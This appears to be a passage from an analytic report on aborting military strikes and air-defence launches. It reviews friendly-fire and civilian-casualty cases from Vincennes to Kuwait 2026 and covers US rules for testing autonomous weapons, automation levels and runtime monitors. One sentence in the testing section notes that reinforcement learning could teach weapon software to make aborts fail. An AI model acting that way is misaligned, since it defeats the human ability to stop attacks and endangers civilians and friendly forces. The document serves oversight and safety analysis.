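The investigation counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised its figure to 42, which the American military reported but did not verify. CENTCOM (2016) described several remedies for the delays. Crews now took off with the no-strike list already loaded on the aircraft, so they depended less on messages sent after launch, and MSF received direct contact details for the US command centre in Afghanistan. Preloading the list is the stronger of these two measures, because software can check coordinates against it before the first shot without waiting for a phone call. A direct number helps only if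 the person who answers has the authority to interrupt an attack before knowing who is carrying it out.

### Children in the Kabul courtyard

In August 2021, as US forces were leaving Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and scores of Afghans at Kabul airport. According to *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), officials had intelligence that another attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August analysts saw such a car stop at what they took for an Islamic State compound, and they followed it. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker. When he reached home, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at the car and killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

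The team directing the strike was in Qatar, while the general who approved the launch commanded ground forces at Kabul airport, Janes reported. Drone operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes before the strike, according to ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle in Kabul*. In that time the driver got out, one child was parking the car, and others were in the car and the courtyard.

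Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later reviewed footage of the Kabul strike. He found physical evidence of a child about two minutes before launch, which the team in Qatar had not seen at the time, according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians finds significant*. Nine seconds before launch, four adults and two children were visible.

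Two minutes is plenty of time to abort before release, and even nine seconds would have been just enough if the crew had acted as quickly as in the earlier 30-second timeline. If the crew had launched anyway, they might still have shifted the missile cold early in its flight if there was an empty spot within reach, which can be hard to find in a built-up city.

The missing condition was information, in the sense that the children were visible on the screen but nobody recognised them. Said thought the first child was easy to miss unless a viewer was really looking. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* called this assessment "remarkably generous", since critics had complained for two decades that such strikes kill children. It asked why nobody with the right training was there to look for them.

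An investigator who already knows there are children in the footage will find them sooner than a crew searching for a bomber, so Said was right to allow for hindsight. But if children are hard to spot by chance, that is a reason to give one person the sole task of looking for them while the rest of the team watches the car.

Said also found confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new facts as support for an existing belief. Once the team watching the car believed it belonged to a bomber, each stop on an aid worker's ordinary rounds could have looked like preparation for an attack. Someone who had not followed the car all day might have interpreted the same courtyard scene differently.

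Just after the launch in the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the CIA warned that civilians were likely to be in the area, possibly including children in the car, according to CNN's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* (2021). Three people familiar with the events told CNN that the warning came seconds before impact, too late to help. The Jerusalem Post's *CIA warned US military of children's presence as drone strike hit Kabul* noted that the exact time of the warning was unclear. Just Security, drawing on CNN and *New York Times* reporting, wrote that CIA analysts had indications of children before the strike but were not sitting with the team that directed it.

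The two versions are compatible, because the analysts could have seen something before the launch and needed time to confirm and report it. If so, the delay was in the reporting, and a shared room or an open voice line might have moved the warning from just before impact to just before launch. But the evidence is weaker than for the rest of the case, because the sources are anonymous and the full inspector general's report is secret. Only a short summary is public, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), which records that Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath. The *Times* obtained 66 redacted pages of a separate Central Command inquiry through a lawsuit, but that inquiry was never finished, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023).

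It is also uncertain whether an earlier warning would have saved the family. The warning concerned bystanders and did not challenge the belief that the car held a bomb meant for the airport, where an attack had just killed scores of people. A commander who held that belief might still have considered the strike justified. He would have had a poor case for striking at that moment, since the car was parked in a courtyard and he could have waited for it to leave. Nobody sent a message that the driver was an aid worker, which would have removed the justification for the strike.

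Said found no violation of the law of war. His finding concerned what the people involved knew and did, and it is consistent with the footage because an avoidable death is not necessarily a crime. The duty to cancel a strike applies when the harm becomes apparent. In Kabul, the harm was visible for two minutes but did not become apparent to anyone who could act.

### Old data and the school at Minab

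On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit the school in Minab, Iran, reportedly because of the outdated intelligence mentioned earlier. The strike was wrong whether or not anything at the scene changed during the attack.

An analyst had reportedly noted the school as early as 2019, but in software that was not connected to the database planners used for targeting. Later, people in the targeting process reportedly bypassed warnings that the data were old. These details come from press accounts, which deserve less weight than the sworn interviews in the Kabul case. If they are accurate, the military had years to correct the entry and failed to do so because two of its own computer systems were not connected.

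This kind of staleness builds up slowly, so planners can set a limit on it in advance. Suppose a building has a 2% chance each year of changing to a protected use. After five years without a check, the chance that the entry is wrong is almost 10%, the abort threshold used earlier. After seven years it is 13%. The 2% rate is invented, and it would be far too low for a building on the edge of a base that is being sold off. But with a rule that blocks strikes on any target left unchecked for five years, nobody would have to guess which building had become a school.

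Warnings about old data may fail because there are too many of them. If most entries in a database are old, most targets carry a warning, and a planner who has to approve hundreds of targets learns to click past it. A warning is harder to ignore if clearing it requires something specific, such as a recent image of the site and the name of the person who looked at it.

The gaps between missile impacts offer a smaller chance to abort than the flight itself, when the Tomahawk's link is available. To use a gap, somebody has to see the first impact through smoke and dust, recognise that the building is a school, and get a message to the next missile. If that takes ten minutes, as in the earlier cruise missile example, only missiles due more than ten minutes after the first can be aborted. If the whole salvo lands within two or three minutes, the gaps are too short to use.

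The Kunduz strike suggests that even ten minutes is optimistic. Callers who knew exactly which building was burning still needed at least 17 minutes to get through, even though they had the right telephone numbers, which teachers in an enemy country do not have. A planner could create a usable gap by sending one missile and checking the result before releasing the others. This gives up surprise and does nothing for the people whom the first missile hits, so it is a poor substitute for checking the building's use before launch.

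### What the strikes have in common

These cases show little evidence of faulty weapons. Nobody could steer the bomb that hit the house in Khan Yunis, but most of the weapons allowed some way to stop the attack. The crew at Grdelica could have withheld the second bomb, the gunship crew at Kunduz could have stopped between any two shots, and the drone crew in Kabul could have waited before firing. The Tomahawk had a data link. Only the first bomb at Grdelica may have been impossible to stop by the time the crew learned of the train.

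The weak point came earlier, when somebody had to notice a reason to stop and treat it as one. The man guiding the bomb at Grdelica was also watching for trains. The officers at Bagram were supporting troops when the hospital's coordinates arrived, and the team following the Corolla was looking for evidence about a bomber. In each case the people best placed to see the problem were busy with the attack. Slowness to notice a reason to stop also caused most of the delay in the drone simulation.

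Software could take over some of this watching, but different failures call for different software. A program that flags small human figures on video might have helped in Kabul, but not in Kunduz, where the crew could see the building well enough but misidentified it. Comparing two sets of coordinates would have been enough there, and that doesn't require artificial intelligence.

Hindsight makes such remedies look more obvious than they were. Investigators start from a known disaster and work back to the signs that people missed, but strikes on the right target also involve anomalies, such as a failed radio, a grid reference that does not quite fit, or an unexplained figure in a doorway. Suppose that nine in ten disastrous strikes and eight in ten ordinary ones involved a communications failure. A commander who aborted after every such failure would prevent most of the disasters, but she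 would also cancel most of her lawful attacks. Inquiries into disasters can establish how often disastrous strikes involve such failures, but not how often ordinary strikes do.

### The aborts that nobody investigates

The ICTY committee's public report describes an apparent abort during an attack on a refugee convoy near Djakovica in Kosovo, two days after the Grdelica bombing. NATO pilots believed they were attacking a military column. According to the committee's reconstruction, the first bomb fell at about 11:10 a.m. At about 12:40 p.m. somebody raised a doubt, because Serb forces did not usually travel in convoys of that size. At around 1 p.m. an order appears to have suspended the attacks until someone could verify the target.

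The order, prompted by late information, stopped the attack and may have saved many of the people still on the road. But between 70 and 75 people were already dead, and the committee reconstructed the attack because of those deaths. If the doubt had arisen at 11:05, the pilots would probably have flown on without attacking, and no tribunal would have heard of the convoy.

The committee wrote that the attack ceased as soon as the crews became aware of civilians, but its own timeline shows some 20 minutes between the first doubt and the order to suspend. One aircraft dropped three more bombs sometime between 12:35 and 12:45. The doubt was about the size of the convoy, and the crews may not have taken it as a sign of civilians. Even so, a rule that suspended attacks on the first serious doubt might have ended this one sooner.

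The committee's selection of incidents was partly deliberate. It asked NATO about incidents in which three or more civilians appeared to have died, and it found very little usable information about attacks that hurt no civilians. This was a sensible way to look for crimes, but it meant that the committee's files would have no record of a crew that saw a bus on a bridge and turned away.

The number of inquiries is a poor measure of how often crews succeed in aborting late. Suppose that in one war crews need to abort late 1,000 times and succeed 900 times, and investigators examine half of the 100 failures. In another war, crews need to abort late 100 times and succeed 50 times, and investigators examine every failure. Both wars produce 50 inquiries, though crews succeeded 90% of the time in the first and 50% in the second.

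Armed forces add the opposite bias when they publish their successes, as Israel did with the missile it diverted in 2014. Combining the two collections does not cancel the biases, because nobody knows how much either one leaves out. Auditors could get a fairer picture by reviewing the recordings of randomly chosen strikes, say one in 50, whether or not anybody had complained. They would find crews who waited for a child to leave a courtyard, and perhaps also children nobody had noticed in strikes thought to have harmed no civilians.

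## Investigations of air-defence errors

The crews in those ground strikes could usually have waited, because a bridge, a hospital and a parked car posed no immediate threat to them. An air-defence crew that waits may lose its ship. It also sees less of its target, which appears as a symbol on a radar display. The software that draws the symbol may also classify the target, recommend an attack or start one.

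Suppose a missile skimming the sea at 280 metres per second first appears on a ship's radar 28 kilometres away. It will hit in 100 seconds. If the crew fires after 40 seconds, an interceptor averaging 820 metres per second meets the missile about 15 seconds later, leaving time for a second shot if the first misses. If the crew spends a further 40 seconds checking the identification, the interceptor meets the missile only 15 seconds before it would hit the ship.

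If the symbol is actually a friendly jet approaching at the same speed, the crew that fired early has 15 seconds to stop its interceptor, which is as long as the whole abort took in the earlier timeline. A ship that can destroy its interceptor saves the six seconds needed to steer it away, but somebody still has to notice the mistake almost immediately.

### How the *Gettysburg* came to fire on its own side

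Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two American F/A-18 jets that were coming in to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The cruiser was coordinating air defence for the carrier's strike group. The first missile destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other jet. The US Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later.

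The threat to the ships was real. Houthi forces in Yemen had tried to attack navy vessels more than 200 times since October 2023, according to Air Force Times. A US official told TWZ that the strike group had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones that night (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* says the group had spent several hours defending itself.

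The confusion began with the planning of that day's strikes on Yemen, in which the cruiser took no part. The air wing's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit involved. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Later, as aircraft returned to the carrier, people on the cruiser came to believe that every aircraft had landed.

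Several systems that could have corrected that belief were not working fully. Link 16, the data network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. Identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers, was failing intermittently. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several faults, including stale IFF data and replies that the ship's displays did not show. The cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

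A change of watch made the IFF fault more dangerous. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the operators who took over did not know about it, so the returning jets looked like unknown contacts to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working system shows replies from 98% of friendly aircraft. A missile never replies, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If a fault hides the replies of 40% of friendly aircraft, that ratio falls to 2.5. Operators who did not know about the fault would still assume a ratio of 50 and overrate the evidence by a factor of 20.

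Even so, the ship had other signs that the jets were friendly. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on the blog Station HYPO, goes further, claiming that at least one operator received a valid IFF reply from the first jet before the cruiser fired. The post is weaker evidence than the navy's own findings, but its claim is consistent with a system that was failing intermittently. If the claim is right, the crew had the decisive information, but it either did not reach the captain or did not persuade him.

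### Who could have stopped the missiles

Hodges decided to fire. Investigators called the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" but acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command failed to raise concerns and relied too much on the ship's technology.

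His superiors also had the power to stop him. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that investigators found the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stepped in before the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired navy captain at RAND, told the publication that subordinate commanders have some leeway to act, and that superiors must override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. This gives the admiral's staff much the same role as the operator of an operator-supervised weapon, because the attack goes ahead unless they object.

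They did not object in time. At 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer with the strike group noticed blue symbols, which mark friendly aircraft, where the display had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread, but for almost five minutes the battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

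That delay was too long, but it probably mattered less than it seems to. The cruiser fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The second jet's crew saw the first missile explode before they saw the next one launch, so there was about a minute at most to save them. An order after two minutes would have helped them no more than one after five. It could still have protected a third jet, which the cruiser was also tracking, and any other friendly aircraft nearby.

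Investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They probably meant the period before launch, when someone could have asked where each returning jet was. The navy expects subordinates to press such a question until a superior answers it, a duty it calls forceful backup. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser as a cause, along with too little joint training. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

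TWZ reports that some people called to cease fire, but others ignored or did not hear them. If the callers used "cease fire" in its official sense, a crew that obeyed at once would still have let the second missile fly on, because only HOLD FIRE requires crews to destroy missiles in flight.

The second jet's pilot switched on his afterburners and told his crewmate to wait one more second before ejecting. They saw the missile's motor burn out. It passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 18 to 37 metres) behind them and exploded in the water. The Washington Times wrote, without citing a source, that it "deactivated before impact". An SM-2 needs the ship's radar to illuminate the target during the final approach, so the cruiser's crew had a way to spoil its aim. The missile may have passed so close without exploding because it received a command, but a faulty fuze or the jet's acceleration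 could also explain the miss. Press accounts of the investigation describe no order to destroy it.

They also leave open why the cruiser did not fire on the third jet. The radio call may have made the crew doubt their reading of the situation, the jet may have identified itself, or it may never have looked threatening. If the call was the reason, it led to the only successful abort that night, and the navy could learn a lot from how the message got through. The engagement log would probably settle both questions.

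The navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers, and has begun 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF problem affected other ships too. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk the group had accumulated. The repairs and training should make a mistaken launch less likely. They won't help a crew that has already fired unless the training also covers what to do when a pilot says the ship is shooting at him.

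### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in eleven days, killing three airmen. The Patriot software itself had misidentified the aircraft, whereas on the *Gettysburg* people had misread faulty data.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator vetoes it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that crews typically left it in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They consider this too short to work out whether a target is false or to check by other means whether it is friendly.

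The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed it was heading for them. They sent an IFF challenge and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. They fired in self-defence and killed both men in the aircraft.

A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes of the error. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which cut the crew off from the wider air picture. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

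The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The battery's own radar was therefore about to provide information that could have saved the aircraft, but the crew's training discouraged waiting for it. If the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting too long would have killed the crew.

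Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody died. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the pilot acted in self-defence on a machine's misidentification.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In his book Army of None, the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. When the track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready" to prepare for a possible shot. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

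According to that account, the people with abort authority did not realise that they had started an attack. Standby had served as a general hold on firing, and the order that lifted it sounded like an order to prepare. A separate command to fire, or a spoken reminder that the system was in automatic mode, would have given someone a chance to object.

The false track had a known cause. Cummings and colleagues explain that Patriot radars operating close together could produce "ghost" targets on one another's screens. They attribute the friendly-fire incidents to problems with the automatic mode. That explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire after receiving false information from the software, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the aircraft.

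The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reached a similar view of the crews' trust in a summary of its findings published in January 2005. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. It also found that IFF performed badly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. The US Army's own assessment, quoted by Cummings and colleagues, was that soldiers were "100% reliant" on the system. The army also conceded that it had no standard for Patriot training and that its procedures for automatic operation were unclear.

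Trusting the system was dangerous in that war because allied sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles. By the board's figures, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. An operator told that the system was 99.99% accurate could reasonably but mistakenly assume that its warnings were almost always right.

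The board recommended giving operators more control through changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended a proper repair of IFF. The US armed forces have since replaced the old encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, with Mode 5. Two decades later, missing Mode 5 replies were among the faults on the *Gettysburg*. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the war, argued in 2017 that operators still needed much deeper training to supervise the system properly.

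### Vincennes and flight 752

People can misread correct data, so more human control does not remove the danger. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, ordered the attack less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

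The navy's investigators compared the data recorded aboard the *Vincennes* with what its crew had reported. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the combat centre told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and transmitting the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators attributed the difference to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack. Like the team following the Corolla in Kabul, the crew interpreted new information to fit what they already believed, though the men on the *Vincennes* had much more reason to fear for their lives.

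The correct altitude was already on the *Vincennes*'s displays, so the crew did not need a link, a second radar or a message to get it. Having one person read it aloud every ten seconds might have been enough to prevent the error. The crew fired the two missiles too close together to leave a useful gap between shots, and the missiles took only about 20 seconds to arrive. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* points out that the *Gettysburg* had far better sensors and networks than the *Vincennes*, which makes its 2024 error harder to understand, although better sensors help only if their data reach the person deciding whether to fire.

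On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their mobile missile launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which was leaving Tehran's airport, therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. Canadian investigators later complained that Iran had offered little evidence for this explanation.

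The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Iran's procedures did not permit an operator without contact to fire, so the lost-link default was to hold fire. He fired a missile anyway, then another about half a minute later after seeing that the target was still flying.

The operator had enough time in the half-minute between launches to reassess the target, but he apparently took the aircraft's survival as a reason to fire again. An attacking missile or jet would probably have manoeuvred or kept going, but a damaged airliner might do the same, so he could not easily have recognised his mistake from the radar. The command centre could have corrected him, so the failed communication mattered more after the first shot than before it. Software could also have enforced the default by locking the launcher until an approval arrived, but an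 enemy could then disarm the battery by jamming its radio.

### The three jets over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, shortly after 7 a.m. local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) confirmed that the shootdown happened during combat involving Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that an investigation had begun. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026), public information in September still did not fully explain why the Kuwaitis had misidentified the jets.

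Three aircraft were lost, and whether anyone could have stopped the later shots depends on the time between them. If the defenders fired all three within ten seconds, they in effect made one decision, and the only practical remedy was better identification beforehand. If two minutes separated the first from the last, a distress call or the sight of an American jet falling could have saved at least one crew. Neither government has officially published the interval.

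An F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot survived. CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, writes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet.

### Comparing the windows

The table sets out roughly how long each window was.

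| Case | Before release | In flight | Between shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | About 20 seconds | Almost none |
| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Seconds | Not relevant |
| F/A-18, 2003 | About 15 seconds to veto | Seconds | Almost none |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Under a minute | Seconds | About half a minute |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Hours to find the faults, far less to check each track | Seconds | Up to about a minute |
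| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The period before release was the longest in every case with known times. It was also the only period when a crew could still gather new information, such as a change of course or a second IFF reply. An extra half-minute before launch is therefore usually more useful than a better destruct command, if the ship or battery can survive the wait.

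No public account of these cases describes anyone deliberately stopping a missile in flight. Israel did order its David's Sling interceptors to self-destruct in 2018, but software could infer the reason for that order from the radar tracks. By contrast, a radar that has misclassified a friendly jet as a missile may continue to do so until impact.

The gap between shots offers a better chance to abort than it did in Kunduz, because a military pilot under attack has a radio and knows what is happening. In the *Gettysburg* incident, the warning reached the right network almost immediately, but no rule turned it into an order to hold fire. A strike group could decide in advance that when any friendly pilot reports being under fire from his own side, every ship holds fire for 30 seconds on tracks it has not confirmed as missiles. The exception for confirmed missiles is essential because a 30-second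 pause would be dangerous during a real attack. An enemy could also imitate the call, so pilots would need an authentication code short enough to say while a missile is approaching.

Airliner crews are in a worse position because they may not know that anyone is tracking them and do not normally listen to military networks. The *Vincennes* broadcast warnings to flight 655, but the airliner's crew had no particular reason to think that a message addressed to an unidentified aircraft was meant for them. The safety of civilian flights therefore depends almost entirely on the defenders checking before they fire.

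### More automation or less

Supporters of more automation can point to how much information these crews failed to combine. Software could compare such information for a hundred tracks in less time than an officer needs to ask about one. It could have detected that the aircraft approaching the *Vincennes* was climbing, or that flight 752 was on an ordinary departure route at an ordinary time. It could also have kept a record of every jet that had left the *Truman* and not yet landed, which could have helped distinguish the two jets, one of which had just been refuelling the other, from cruise missiles.

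Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard when many missiles arrive together. If ten appear at once and the crew has 60 seconds to fire, an operator who must approve each shot has six seconds per track. That is less than half the time Patriot crews had to veto a shot, and even that is widely considered too short. Cummings and colleagues list overload and biased judgement among the problems of automating too little.

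But software that combines data can also introduce errors. On the *Gettysburg*, the faults included IFF replies that did not match up with the network that merges radar tracks from several ships and aircraft. Analysts of the *Vincennes* shootdown have proposed that the computers gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant navy aircraft that was descending. A sailor who typed in the old number would then have read the navy aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. A more automated system could have passed the same error directly to the launcher.

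Cummings and colleagues also warn about automating too much. Operators lose track of what the system is doing, their skills decline, and the software works poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. The 2003 incidents fit this description closely. A Tornado descending towards its base with a dead transponder was an everyday risk over Kuwait, but the classification rules had no suitable category for it.

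"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, so that each stage can be automated to a different degree. In air defence, this favours extensive automation of the first two stages, because people are slow to correlate information, and less automation of the last. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado would have benefited from software that displayed the reasons for its classification and warned that the aircraft was also on a route commonly used by returning aircraft. The crew that shot down Lieutenant White needed an extra step before launch.

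Ballistic missile attacks that move too fast for anyone to approve each shot need an exception. Even then, a battery could fire automatically only when a second radar at a different site also detects the missile. A false track caused by interference at one battery would probably fail that test, while a real missile would usually pass it. A battery whose communications equipment is still in a crate, as it was for the battery that shot down the Tornado, could not use this rule. Its commander should decide before the first track appears whether to allow automatic fire based on a single radar or not allow it at all.

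## How abort functions are tested

Armed forces can check whether their abort rules work before a war by changing the information about a target during a test and timing the response. For example, an air-defence unit could feed its crew a false radar track and see whether they hold fire when a second radar doesn't detect the target. However, an abort that works in a test on a desert range may still fail over a town.

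### What the US requires before fielding

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which contains the termination clause, also sets the main US testing rules for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Verification checks that the hardware and software meet their specification, and validation checks that the weapon does what its users need. Developmental tests look for faults while engineers can still change the design. In operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon under realistic conditions, which must include "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Against an abort function, such an adversary would jam the link, forge abort orders, and switch methods when one failed.

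Before a new autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must also verify that trained operators can readily understand its controls, see its status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive sets no time limit for these procedures, so they can be clear but still slow. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military needs, but not the testing itself. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

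Testing has to resume when the weapon changes, including when machine learning changes it. The directive calls a system's current status, such as a loitering munition searching, diving or climbing away, its operating state. A "state transition matrix" records which states the system can move between. Testers may have to examine each new state, and a change to the matrix may require fresh tests of the whole system. This is useful for aborts because a software update that left a munition unable to go from diving to climbing away would change the matrix, even if the munition still hit every target.

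A change of orders can matter as much to testing as a change of software. Just Security describes drones made by Anduril that can carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, although operators reportedly have to approve each attack. Tests in which an operator approves attacks would show little about how quickly the same operator could veto one. The directive tells commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, which should stop them from switching from approval to veto without further trials.

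The rules do not cover weapons that an operator guides by laser, so they do not require tests of steering a missile away from its target after launch ("shifting cold"). They also set no minimum success rate. Tests must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees work to set minimum thresholds.

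### No explicit requirement to change the facts

The directive does not expressly require a test in which the facts change after launch. It arguably implies one, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage. If a munition hits a radar after a school bus has parked beside it, the strike is probably an unintended engagement, so a thorough tester would include that scenario. But a tester who ran realistic attacks on radars, with jamming and decoys but nothing new arriving near the target after launch, could also plausibly claim to have complied with the directive.

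The most relevant official guidance is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate how quickly a system responds to its users, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour by the system. In the bus example, however, the munition behaves as expected but the street has changed. Response time is also only part of the delay. Testers who start timing when the operator sends the order measure about 7 of the 15 seconds that an abort took in the earlier 30-second flight.

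The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains software with rewards, which could in principle teach it to make aborts fail. The directive's general duty to test still applies to software that uses either method, but testers have to work out for themselves how to test it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends an interface that lets testers inject unexpected events, alter sensor readings and override the controls. Testers would need this to put a bus beside a radar halfway through a test attack. According to the guidebook, there are "no clear and established standards" for testing the department's ethical principles for AI, which include the ability to disengage a misbehaving system. It adds that safety is harder to establish when human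 oversight is remote or time-lagged, and that reaction time alone may be a poor measure of how well people and machines work together.

The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, in which a separate, predictable program monitors the autonomous software and can put the system into a safe state. Testers can then try riskier scenarios without losing the aircraft. In service, the same program would act as a machine veto. It needs a boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, which the guidebook calls a significant challenge to define, and it must be tested too. Testers should record each time the program intervenes during an abort test. Otherwise they may credit the weapon with an abort that would not have happened without the test equipment.

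NATO's 2021 AI strategy and, in nearly the same words, the American principle of reliability call for testing and assurance throughout a system's life, within well-defined uses. What gets tested therefore depends largely on who defines the use. If the definition is "attacking radars in open desert", a tester has no reason to include a bus in the test. Britain's defence safety standard, Def Stan 00-056, requires a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. A designer who listed "weapon continues after an abort order" as a hazard would need evidence that it was under control, but the standard does not prescribe a late-change test.

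### Designing an abort test

A useful test starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, a force might claim that its crews will stop at least 95% of attacks when a reason to stop appears 20 seconds or more before impact. Testers then choose the conditions to vary, such as these:

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Time left when the facts change | 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds |
| Link to the weapon | Good, intermittent or lost |
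| Source of the information | Weapon's camera, distant analyst or people on the ground |
| Clarity of the information | Clear or ambiguous |
| Weapons in flight | 1, 4 or 12 |

If an abort takes 15 seconds from start to finish, most aborts ordered with five seconds left should fail. Those trials help testers find the latest time at which an abort can work. Testers also check whether the weapon follows its preset default when the link is lost. They should also send some orders with forged codes, to see whether the weapon rejects them, and some genuine orders with expired codes, to see whether crews notice the rejection.

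The crew flies what looks like an ordinary mission without knowing whether the facts will change. The software's developers should not know the scenarios either, so that they cannot tune a weapon to recognise one particular bus. The Department of Defense's manual already requires testers to withhold an independent set of test data from developers.

Timing should start when the bus becomes visible or the clinic's staff pick up the telephone. Everyone who would handle the warning in a real attack has to take part, including the analyst, headquarters staff and the controller. A test of the gunship alone would not have shown why the warning at Kunduz arrived so late.

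Testers need to count both missed aborts and needless ones, because a crew that aborts every attack never misses a necessary abort. Some test missions should therefore include no change in the situation, and others should include a harmless change, such as a lorry that passes the target and drives on. Suppose a crew misses 2 of 60 necessary aborts and needlessly stops 30 of 200 valid attacks. Whether that is acceptable depends on the value of the 30 lost strikes and the harm from the 2 wrong ones, as in the formula for the decision threshold.

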